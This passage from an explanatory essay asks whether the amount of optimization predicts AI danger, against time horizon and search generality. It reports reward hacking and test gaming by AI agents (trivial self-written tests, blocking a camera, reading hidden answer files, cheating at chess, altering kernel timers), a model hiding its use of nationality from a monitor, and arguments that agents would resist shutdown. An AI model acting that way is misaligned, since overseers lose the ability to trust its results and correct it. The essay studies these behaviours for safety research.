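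Best-of-n is also much less exposed to runaway scores. In the example above, the density ratio at t = 1,000 is ten million, and best-of-n needs ten million samples to reach that. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, proved that for a broad family of heavy tails, the average score from best-of-n grows no faster than a power of ln n. In experiments, they also raised a proxy's scores to powers as high as 10 while preserving their order. Best-of-n would return the same answers after this change, because it uses only the ranking. But when they trained on the altered scores with a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model collapsed.

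Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of real reward models have heavy tails. They examined two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts from a chatbot looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random sequences. Starling's scores on random sequences were harder to classify. They then searched automatically for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that produced the highest-scoring of these 1% of the time would diverge from the chatbot by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, far less than ordinary selection could achieve with the same divergence.

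Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Zhang and colleagues found that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but that training a model to exploit one could produce heavier tails. A reward model's tails on ordinary prompts may therefore be a poor guide to what a more intensive search would find.

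### How true value changes with each bit

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) kept only the top fraction of options by proxy score and plotted their average true value against the bits of selection. The proxy's errors in these examples were independent of true value.

When true value and error both followed bell curves, each additional bit of selection raised true value. When true value lay between 0 and 1 and the error was exponential, true value rose and then levelled off. With power-law errors, true value rose, then fell sharply, and eventually returned to its average without selection.

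The three curves differ because their errors overshoot the selection threshold by different amounts. An option with low true value passes only if it has a large error. Power-law errors overshoot by an amount proportional to their size, so among the options that pass, the worse ones tend to have the highest proxy scores. Exponential errors overshoot by the same average amount wherever the threshold is, so a higher proxy score stops being evidence of higher value. Bell-curve errors overshoot by less and less as the threshold rises, so options with higher true value keep an advantage.

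For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule: selection may become counterproductive when the program keeps a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between the proxy and true value. With a correlation of 0.9, the program can safely keep the top 49%, which is about one bit of selection. With a correlation of 0.99, it can safely apply 2.8 bits. Safely keeping the top 1%, or 6.6 bits, requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are very strict, and they would not be needed if the errors followed a bell curve.

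They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose proxy underestimated how addictive its content was. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between the proxy and the true goal was 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

### Errors that depend on quality

Selection is most harmful when the largest errors occur on bad outputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which the proxy's error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value, so the proxy looks equally reliable everywhere. But the error has a heavier tail for worse outputs, so the average true value of the selected outputs falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

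Errors with thinner tails can do more damage than errors with heavier ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies a case in which the true value cannot fall below zero and large errors occur mainly when it is low. The average true value after selecting for scores above m then falls at the same rate as the chance of an error above m, whether that rate is 1/m² or 1/m⁴. It falls faster with the thinner tail, 1/m⁴, because an extreme error is then stronger evidence of a low true value.

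Majka and El-Mhamdi also proved that when true value and error jointly follow a bell curve and true value varies more than error, selection keeps raising true value, whatever the correlation between the two. Their description of this as showing that dependence doesn't change the outcome for light tails is too broad. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, utility follows a bell curve, and errors are large for outputs within one standard deviation of average utility and zero for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores, so average true utility cannot keep rising as it would with independent errors.

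Kwa and colleagues think that some kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization even though reward models appear light-tailed. If so, developers would need to know which outputs have the large errors, in addition to measuring the tails of a reward model's scores.

### Why distance cannot rank vulnerability

Wahi gives an upper limit on how much the proxy's average error can change with distance. If the error always lies within a range of width M, then for a policy that diverges from the base by d nats,

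change in average error ≤ M√(d/2).

If the proxy and the true reward both run from 0 to 1, the difference between them has a range, M, of at most 2. Guaranteeing that the average difference changes by no more than 0.1 then requires a divergence of at most 0.005 nats. Best-of-2 already has about 0.19 nats under the usual formula, so the guarantee is of little use for ordinary sampling. The error also might not grow with divergence, even though the limit on its change does.

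An example with three outputs shows that distance from the base policy cannot rank policies by how much they exploit the proxy. The base policy produces each output a third of the time. All three have a true reward of zero, but the proxy scores the second output 1 and the others 0. One policy produces the first output 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. It diverges from the base policy by 0.280 nats, and the proxy's average error falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Another policy raises the second output's share to 40%, at the expense of the third. It diverges by only 0.013 nats, but the average error rises to 0.40. Because all three outputs have the same true reward, the example does not show any loss of quality.

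Wahi's second example does include such a loss. It has five possible outputs, and the most common one, with a base probability of 50%, is worthless. Proxy A overrates two rare, poor outputs, with base probabilities of 3.5% and 0.5%. Proxy B overrates the common worthless one. Wahi specifies every probability and reward, so one can calculate the average true reward for any number of candidates.

| Candidates | Bits of selection | True reward, proxy A | True reward, proxy B |
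|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 64 | 6.00 | 0.35 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.10 | below 0.001 |

Best-of-8 sampling, which applies three bits of selection, more than doubles the true reward under proxy A and almost eliminates it under proxy B. KL divergence would rank the two proxies in the wrong order. It is 1.11 nats under proxy A but can never exceed 0.69 nats under proxy B, because the output that proxy B favours already has half the probability under the base policy.

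Restricting the method of optimization doesn't reliably help either. Wahi also tested a simple mathematical stand-in for changing a model's instructions, with a limit on how far it could shift the probabilities. The true reward ended at 0.60 under proxy A, because the limit kept the stand-in from concentrating on the rare bad outputs, but at 0.04 under proxy B, because the error could be reached within that limit. Wahi concludes that distance, the size of the shift, "is not a substitute for identifying the error".

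These examples show what is possible, but a five-output model cannot establish how often real proxies resemble A or B. The examples are also consistent with part of the magnitude view. Under proxy A, the same selection procedure is helpful at 3 bits and harmful at 10, so the amount of selection matters a great deal once the proxy is fixed.

### The reply that more search finds more errors

Supporters of the magnitude view reply that every realistic proxy has errors, and that optimization selects for the ones that raise the score. Arbital's article *Goodhart's Curse* argues that even if a proxy is unbiased in the region where people developed it, optimizing for a high score favours places where the score exceeds the true value.

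Selection does find larger errors, but it may also raise true value. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of true value and error, which are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs then has an average proxy score of 4.58, with 2.29 from true value and 2.29 from error. With a million outputs, both parts would be larger, so the proxy would overrate the selected output by more, but that output would also have a higher true value on average.

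Wahi's analysis supports a more limited version of the reply. If one method can produce every policy that a second method can, the first method's largest possible proxy error is at least as great as the second's. Giving the same optimizer a larger budget therefore cannot reduce the worst case, though a particular search may never find it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion, proving within a formal model that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless people specify the proxy with an astronomical number of bits. These bits measure information about the true objective, not the number of candidates. The paper also proves that a suitable proxy can improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. This supports the idea that optimization can turn from useful to catastrophic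 as it becomes stronger, but it doesn't identify how many selection bits this takes.

More selection makes outcomes worse only under certain conditions. The proxy's errors must differ between outputs, since a constant error changes no ranking, and the search must be able to reach the outputs that the proxy overrates. In addition, either the errors must grow faster than true value among the highest-scoring outputs, or the largest errors must belong to bad outputs. On the first possibility, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimization remains useful when true value has the heavier tail, and becomes useless or harmful as the error's tail grows heavier by comparison. A comment on *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse* gives a simple case. If the feature people care about has a maximum and the noise does not, the options that look best in a large enough pool are mostly the ones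 with the most noise.

Which errors are harmful can also depend on the optimization method. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy-gradient training, which gradually makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A bad output can slow this training even when the proxy ranks it below the best one, because the model may stall near the bad output before reaching the best. Best-of-n discards the same bad output whenever another output in the pool scores higher.

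*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* cites a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that, under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward function makes it possible to raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. People will almost certainly leave something out when the task is ambitious, but the result shows only that a decline in true reward is possible, not that it is inevitable. The post also cites a result by Cassidy Laidlaw that limits the gap between proxy and true reward when their correlation is above a given minimum.

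More selection produces a system that gathers resources or resists correction only if the score favours outputs that lead to that behaviour. True reward can fall without the score favouring such outputs. With independent heavy-tailed errors, extreme selection returns true utility to the base policy's average, which wastes the computation but doesn't make the system more dangerous than before. Selecting with a reward model that overrates long answers mainly produces long answers. Wentworth argues that on hard tasks the score would favour outputs that lead to gathering resources or resisting correction, but a score that ignores what happens after the next reply doesn't reward a plan for resources it would use later.

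## The objection that the time horizon matters more

One reader of Yudkowsky's post on measuring optimization in bits imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a particular coin from landing heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, to power an endless search for signs that it was tricked and the coin still exists. By Yudkowsky's measure, all of this is slightly less than one bit of optimization.

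The figure is so low because the AI's preference ordering has only two levels, heads and not heads, and without the AI each would have a chance of about one half. Hiding the coin in a drawer would score the same one bit as building the Dyson sphere, so the measure doesn't account for the means the AI uses. It also doesn't account for how far ahead the AI secures its goal. Raising the chance of success from 99% to 99.9999% doesn't move the outcome any higher in the ordering, although that improvement takes nearly all the effort and creates all the danger to anyone else.

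Some critics put the time horizon ahead of the amount of optimization, mainly because gathering resources and disabling opponents usually set an optimizer back now and help it later. It has a reason to do them only if it counts the later benefit. An AI that cared about the coin only until midnight, for example, would have no use for a structure that takes centuries to build.

Bits of selection don't measure how far ahead a program's goal extends. Suppose a program writes 1,000 business plans for a shop and keeps the one with the highest predicted sales this week. Another program takes the same 1,000 plans and keeps the one with the highest predicted market share in ten years. Both apply 9.97 bits of selection, but the second is more likely to choose a plan for buying up rivals.

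### Long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) makes a long horizon part of the definition of the systems it proposes that governments control. It defines a *long-term planning agent* as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Michael Cohen, the lead author, told the Center for AI Policy in a 2024 interview that the central example in current research is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect reward over a long period.

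CHAI, the Berkeley center where Cohen did this research, summarizes the main proposal in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024). Under the proposal, governments would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and would strictly control the resources needed to build them.

Cohen's argument for this is that a very advanced reinforcement learner will be good at maximizing its reward, and that maximizing reward over a long period requires removing anything that could interrupt the reward, including people who might switch the system off. The chance of an interruption never falls to zero, so the agent can always reduce it a little further by using more energy. The AI in the coin example builds its Dyson sphere for the same reason.

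The *Science* article focuses on systems that nobody can test safely. A realistic test of whether an agent would escape human control has to give it a chance to escape, and the agent might succeed. Testers could use a simulation instead, but an agent that recognized the simulation would have a reason to behave well until its developers released it. Cohen expects such tests to work for years and then fail on the first agents that can recognize them.

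Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless, or even "magnificent", and that a ban would stop some of them too. But nobody knows how to tell which ones are safe. Systems that only imitate people would be exempt, because Cohen expects even a very capable imitator to act about as effectively as the people it copies.

This proposal still depends partly on the amount of optimization. It applies only to agents that have both a long horizon and enough capability to escape control, and Cohen suggests estimating capability partly from training compute. This differs from bits of selection, since a developer could add an enormous search at inference time without changing the training compute. *Position* (2025) argues for basing regulation on the sequences of actions that an agent carries out autonomously, which would at least account for what the system does after training.

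The argument is weaker when used to claim that only long horizons are dangerous. An agent with a short horizon has no reason to prepare for the distant future, but it may still do serious damage. For example, an agent that considers only the next hour could crash a market within that hour if doing so raised its score.

Cohen has also proposed a design with a short horizon. A reinforcement learner talks to a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward from the current episode. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent might predict how its advice would affect the outside world, but those effects couldn't change its reward. The design is inconvenient for work that requires constant contact with the economy. In a talk abstract, Cohen lists short-sightedness among several ways to remove the incentive to block human control, and concludes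 that all of them appear to reduce capability.

### An experiment that shortens the horizon

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a less restrictive form of short-sightedness at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step t, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected total of all the rewards still to come:

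r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T).

MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r(t) + A(t),

where A(t) is a judgement by a person or another model of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can therefore learn to follow a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, whereas an ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence later states and rewards.

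They compared the two methods in three environments, giving both the same rewards. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass its own tests. A second model rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training often repeated one trivial test ten times. For a function meant to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its code did much better on separate tests.

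In another environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the application. The experimenters constructed the data so that cash flow indicated the right answer 70% of the time and nationality always did. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could earn an average reward of at most 0.4.

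Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than is possible without using nationality, though a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. The model's summaries described similar finances more negatively for English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, than for Welsh ones. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in an application, this model's accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model's accuracy hardly changed, and it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

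The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want the agent to push in only one box. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon in this environment from one step to the full 50. With accurate approval, the one-step agent did the task as intended, and camera-blocking became more common as the horizon grew. With very noisy approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but at some intermediate horizons they still performed well without hacking.

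Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the released data to calculate rates for a neural-network version. The agent with ordinary training finished with a hacking rate of 91.5% and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent's rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

These results bear on the dispute because the experimenters changed the horizon and kept the rewards the same. But MONA is a training method, so the results don't measure inference-time optimization. The main Camera Dropbox agent does, however, resemble a program that searches over plans. It uses the value iteration algorithm to calculate the best actions from a complete description of the grid, and with a horizon of M steps, it looks M steps ahead before it acts. A system could do the same calculation at inference time.

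The comparison doesn't completely isolate the horizon, because looking further ahead takes more computation, and Farquhar and colleagues didn't match their agents by divergence from a common base policy. But in a further test, they used MONA to train a neural network that always blocked the camera, and it learned to behave as intended. The training reduced hacking while moving the policy far from where it started. If the original network would have behaved as intended in one episode out of 1,000, a network that always did so would diverge from it by at least ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats.

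No single horizon is safe for every task. When the experimenters modified the grid so that the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, it could look further ahead without learning to block it. Developers wouldn't normally know how many steps the shortest hack takes. A short-sighted agent can also begin a hack by accident if the first step brings an immediate reward, which is why Farquhar and colleagues offer no proof that MONA prevents multi-step hacking.

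A long horizon can also come from the score. In one version of the loan experiment, approval for a summary depended on the decision a frozen model then made from it. The model in training optimized only one step, but it again learned to convey nationality through tone. In best-of-n sampling, as with the shop's business plans, the horizon comes entirely from the proxy.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect. It also rules out good plans that the overseer can't appreciate. Heath replaced the accurate approval with a learned classifier and saw no hacking in the best run, but the agent completed the task only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so much of the shortfall in performance may come from too little training.

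### Long runs with short goals

A system can run for a long time without planning for the distant future. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten consecutive games of Wordle, in which the player deduces a five-letter word from coloured hints. The models kept everything from earlier games in memory. They could also access a simulated file system where the experimenters had hidden the answer in a file, and reading that file counted as a hack.

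Each model played 20 of these ten-game runs. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all hacked, often only after several games. Once a model had read the answer file, it almost always read it again in later games. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 didn't hack in this setting.

Nobody selected among the models' outputs or changed their parameters during these runs, so the bits of selection and the divergence from each model's base policy were both zero. Yet a model could play the first game honestly and cheat in the tenth. A measure of added optimization can't detect that change, because the base policy itself behaves differently as its memory fills up.

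Some of the delay could be chance. A model with a constant 5% chance of finding the file in each game would find it within ten games in 40% of runs. Chance doesn't explain the repetition well, but a model that has found the file knows where to look next time, so it may repeat the hack without having become more inclined to cheat. Roth and colleagues grant that a model might open a file out of curiosity, though they also found reasoning in which models acknowledged the rules before breaking them.

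The experiment also doesn't test the time horizon in Cohen's sense. Winning a game of Wordle is a short-term goal, and a system doesn't need to prepare for the tenth game during the first. The result is evidence that running longer with a persistent memory gives a system more opportunities to discover a hack and reuse it.

Hacks can take many steps in much longer runs. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 software projects that would take human experts an estimated 40 to 400 hours each. Agents tried to exploit the environment or the tests in 13.8% of 1,300 runs, and some of these attempts took more than 30 steps. That rate alone doesn't show that length causes hacking, because the benchmark has no matching short projects. However, *SpecBench* (2026) reports that hacking increases with program size.

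### Adding up divergence over a trajectory

Supporters of the magnitude view can reply that horizon does appear in the numbers if one measures divergence over the whole trajectory. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of everything it writes is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each given what came before. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the logarithm of the density ratio has one term for each token. Averaging over trajectories from the optimized policy gives the chain rule:

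KL of the trajectory = sum of the average KL at each token.

Responses from the environment add nothing to this sum. Given the same history, a response from a website or compiler has the same probability under either policy, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero.

An average of 0.01 nats per token is a slight change. It is about enough to turn an even choice between two words into a choice of 57% to 43%. But over 10,000 tokens it adds up to

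0.01 × 10,000 = 100 nats.

Best-of-n sampling would need about 7 × 10⁴³ candidates to reach that divergence under the usual formula.

The reply is right about guarantees. At 100 nats, the KL ceiling on harm offers no protection unless the base policy's own chance of harm is below about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A developer who reports only the per-token figure could therefore make a long trajectory look much better protected than it is. Fixing the total KL budget avoids this, but the agent can still use all of it on a few actions. Researchers have tested what happens when chats get longer under the same total budget.

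The sum also improves on outcome bits in the coin example. If the base policy would have put the coin in a drawer, it would rarely take any of the actions needed to build a Dyson sphere. The total divergence would therefore be far above one bit and reflect the means the AI used.

A construction project lasting centuries would require a large divergence from the base policy only if the AI did the building itself. Suppose the AI instead sent one command that launched an independent construction program, and the base policy would have sent that command once in a million times. A policy that always sent it, and otherwise behaved like the base policy, would diverge by ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats. Everything the program did afterward would count as a response from the environment and add nothing to the divergence.

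A long document can have a large divergence without being dangerous. Suppose a model writes a 10,000-token history of bridges, and optimization has made it slightly more likely to use shorter words throughout, which adds 0.01 nats of divergence per token. The total divergence is 100 nats, though the facts are the same. Now suppose an agent follows the base policy for 10,000 tokens except at one point, where it always disables a security log. If the base policy would do this once in a billion times, the divergence is only 20.7 nats, about a fifth of that from the change in style.

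Hacking can also shorten a trajectory. In the runs that Desai and colleagues studied, attempts to hack used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work. If both diverged from a base policy at the same rate per token, the hacking attempt's total divergence would be 2 to 20 times smaller. Farquhar and colleagues object more broadly that a policy's distance from its starting point isn't directly connected to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise.

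For the Wordle runs, an evaluator could get a sum above zero by comparing the model with a copy that starts each game with an empty memory. If the copy hacked 5% of the time and the model hacked 95% of the time after an earlier hack, each game after a hack would add at least 2.65 nats. The comparison would detect the change in behaviour, but it would also detect a model that had learned a better opening guess.

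The total divergence doesn't have to grow with the time horizon. Suppose a model would adopt a particular long-term goal in 1% of its runs, and optimization selects exactly those runs. The divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, whether the model then pursues the goal for an hour or for ten years.

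## The objection that the generality of the search matters more

Another reader of Yudkowsky's post on measuring optimization compared two tasks that each ask for a string of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two strings pass, all zeros and all ones, so Yudkowsky's measure gives

10,000,000 − log₂ 2 = 9,999,999 bits.

In the second task, the string has to make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. Many more strings pass this test, so the second task takes fewer bits, but it is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can complete.

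Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people immediately see a short program that solves it. Someone who could only guess strings and find out whether each one passed would find the task harder than the song. (Yudkowsky describes the strings as alternating, but there are exactly two of those as well, so the figure is the same.) He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and said in the same discussion that he does not equate it with some number of bits in an arbitrary domain.

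Best-of-n sampling from random strings would need about 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹ draws to match the trivial program, but the program can only print a string. Some critics of the magnitude view conclude that very heavy optimization can be harmless if the search is narrow, and that the range of actions, means and domains the search can cover matters more than the amount of optimization.

Supporters of the magnitude view can answer that the comparison should be with the language model's usual answers rather than with coin flips. If the model already writes the short program in half of its answers, requiring the program adds only one bit.

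*How to measure optimisation power*, a later discussion of the same measure, contains an example that doesn't rely on an obvious pattern. One problem is to find what to add to a given number to reach a given total. Another is to find which variables to set to true so that a given logical formula is true. If each problem has exactly one 64-bit solution, solving either takes 64 bits of optimization. But a pocket calculator can do the subtraction, whereas a program that could quickly solve any such formula could also break most of the encryption in use.

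A participant in that discussion complained that the measure gives a score for a single problem, while the word "power" suggests a general ability. Another recommended averaging an agent's performance over environments generated by random programs. That would measure generality directly, but nobody can calculate the average exactly, and the result depends on how much weight each environment gets.

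### Search inside a game

A chess engine searches intensively within a narrow domain. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) describes engines as heuristic search algorithms that treat chess as a logic puzzle. In a basic tree search, the engine lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and continues to a chosen depth. It scores the positions at the end of each line and works backwards, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. Then it plays the first move of the best line.

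If every position has 32 legal moves, looking two moves ahead for each side covers 32⁴ positions, or about a million. The engine still plays one of 32 moves, which is at most 5 bits of selection relative to a random legal move. A deeper search may choose a better move, but it can't raise that maximum. Over a game of 40 engine moves, the total could reach 200 bits, a density ratio of 2²⁰⁰.

The ceiling on harm equals the density ratio times p, the base policy's chance of harm. A ratio as large as 2²⁰⁰ would normally make this ceiling useless, but here p is zero for any harm outside the game, such as emptying a bank account, so the ceiling is zero too. That is because the program can generate only legal chess moves and the receiving program uses them only to update a board, not because the goal is modest or the search is weak.

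A general agent can pursue the same goal by other means. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to win games of chess or Go against another model, starting from favourable positions. The opponent's configuration revealed the address of a game engine, and calling that engine counted as cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to cheat, GPT-6 Sol tried in 82% of the games, and Grok 4.7 tried in all of them.

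Whether an agent uses other means depends on more than its access to them. In the chess task, agents cheated much less when the prompt asked them to demonstrate "chess ability with other players" than when it asked them to beat the best chess algorithms. Good behaviour in one domain also may not carry over to another. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to cheat in 2% of the board games, but in every episode of a task where it prepared work for a client and could read a competitor's version.

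### Bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that strong optimization can make an AI system safer. He says people associate optimization with danger because they imagine open-ended goals and few limits on resources. He proposes instead building AI as a collection of services that each do a bounded task. Optimizing a system for such a task removes abilities that use resources without helping with the task. Just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers, an efficient translation system can't plan a vehicle's route.

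The argument requires an objective that is bounded in space, time and scope, so that distant effects add nothing to the system's score. The objective must also penalize resource use and side effects, so that stronger optimization reduces both.

Suppose a program has to plan today's 100 parcel deliveries. Buying the depot next door costs money and can't raise the number of deliveries above 100, so if the program's score penalizes spending, a more thorough search is less likely to choose that plan. If the score ignores spending, buying the depot ties with an ordinary plan that also delivers every parcel. If the score also counts deliveries over the next ten years, buying the depot may win.

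Drexler is mainly concerned with optimization during a system's development. Selecting among a finished model's outputs can't remove any of its abilities, although a bounded score can still influence which plan is chosen, as in the parcel example.

Large general models weaken the argument from cost. A company can train one model and use it for translation, programming and route planning, so each service gets the other abilities at almost no extra cost, and optimizing the translation service no longer removes them. Drexler does allow for systems that combine broad knowledge with bounded tasks, and suggests controlling the information and resources they receive. For example, a component can't pass on information it doesn't have. Controlling information is less effective when the model has already learned from much of the internet.

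Drexler also accepts that some bounded services are risky. One example is XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to make conversations as long as possible. It only talks, but it can absorb a lot of people's attention. Drexler adds that harmless components might behave in unexpected ways when people combine them.

### Profiles instead of one number

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

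- Underspecification is how far the system can accomplish a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

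For a literature review, a search engine needs a person to enter the queries and choose the papers, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues say the robots lack agency because their actions affect only the product they are making. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) adopts the same four characteristics as a loose description of agentic AI.

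*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) includes generality, which is not on that list. It rates systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, physical, or one the system can affect only through people. An agent with tightly limited control scores 1 for efficacy in a simulation and 3 in the physical world.

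| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a Go program | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo, a self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy rating, but AlphaGo can affect only the outcome of a game. Generality can't replace bits as a single measure of danger, because a Waymo car is rated less general than ChatGPT-3.5 but can run somebody over.

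Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a model's profile can change when developers give it new tools or use it in a new setting. Selection bits and divergence may not reflect this change. A model newly connected to a payment system still has zero bits of selection if it writes one answer, and zero divergence if the reference is the same model with the same connection.

Profiles have the opposite weakness. They don't record whether a system writes one plan or keeps the best of 1,000, so an inspector who saw only the profile could miss a large increase in search. The ratings are also judgements, not measurements on a common scale, so they don't show whether raising efficacy from 2 to 3 adds as much risk as raising generality by one point.

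### Three meanings of "narrow"

People who argue that a narrow search is safe can mean three things by "narrow". A *narrow target* is one that few outcomes satisfy. A *narrow action set* limits what the system can affect. A *narrow generator* can propose only one kind of candidate, such as a chess move. A chess engine is narrow in all three ways, whereas the agents in *CheatBench* had a narrow target but could read files and call other programs.

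Bits of optimization mostly measure how narrow the target is, since it takes more bits to hit a target that fewer outcomes satisfy. But a narrow target can make bad means more likely when the generator is general. Suppose an agent solves a problem honestly in 10% of its attempts and fools the checker in 0.1%. If a program samples attempts until one passes, about 1% of the accepted solutions are fraudulent. If a harder problem reduces honest success to 0.01% and leaves the rate of fraud unchanged, about 91% of the accepted solutions are fraudulent.

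If a generator can't produce fraudulent solutions, their share stays at zero however hard the problem is. *Agents are dangerous* describes the other extreme, a general-purpose search limited only by its model of the world. Such a search can cover plans to change the checker, persuade the person who runs it or buy a better computer, if its model includes those possibilities.

### Ten thousand agents and a proof

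In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce unlimited speeds in finite time, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how they found the proof.

The agents ran on a general model. They could run code, read a saved copy of the internet and send messages to others in their group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. During this work the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours on a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

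The bits of selection can't be calculated from the number of agents alone. Keeping the best of 10,000 independent proofs would be 13.3 bits, but these agents built on one another's work. OpenAI also used its coding tool, Codex, to pass useful ideas between groups, and gave the agents their own solution to a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The true figure could be far from 13.3 bits. Estimating it would require knowing the chance that one agent would write the proof without selection or help.

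The target was extremely narrow, because Lean accepts only a valid proof of the exact statement. But the generator was general, and the agents could run arbitrary code. The Lean check guarantees that the theorem is true regardless of how the agents found the proof, so it can't guarantee that their methods were harmless. OpenAI relied on isolating and monitoring the agents to prevent harm.

Phan and colleagues show how an agent searching for a correct proof can still break the rules. They asked agents to prove open conjectures independently, and planted links to existing proofs. Depending on the model, agents tried to cheat in 52% to 98% of episodes. Lean would accept a correct proof from the planted archive, just as it would accept an original one.

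Machine checking supports part of the generality objection, because it lets people use the result of an enormous search without trusting the agents' account of it. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, and they need some other way to limit what the agents do while searching.

### Fast programs for graphics chips

A *GPU kernel* is a program that runs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a graphics chip. The target for AI agents that write kernels also looks narrow, since a kernel should give the right output as quickly as possible. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, created a benchmark of 235 such problems at the chipmaker NVIDIA. A kernel with correct output gets the score

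(b − s) / ((k − s) + (b − s)),

where k is its running time, b is the running time of an already optimized kernel, and s is an estimate of the shortest time the hardware allows. If s is 50 microseconds and b is 100, a kernel that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67. Matching the optimized kernel scores 0.5, reaching the hardware limit scores 1, and incorrect output scores 0.

While using agents to create those optimized kernels, Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, as reward hacks.

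| Common exploits | How it works | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Calculates with less precise numbers, then converts the result | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered timer | Replaces functions that measure running time | 134 | 3.3% |
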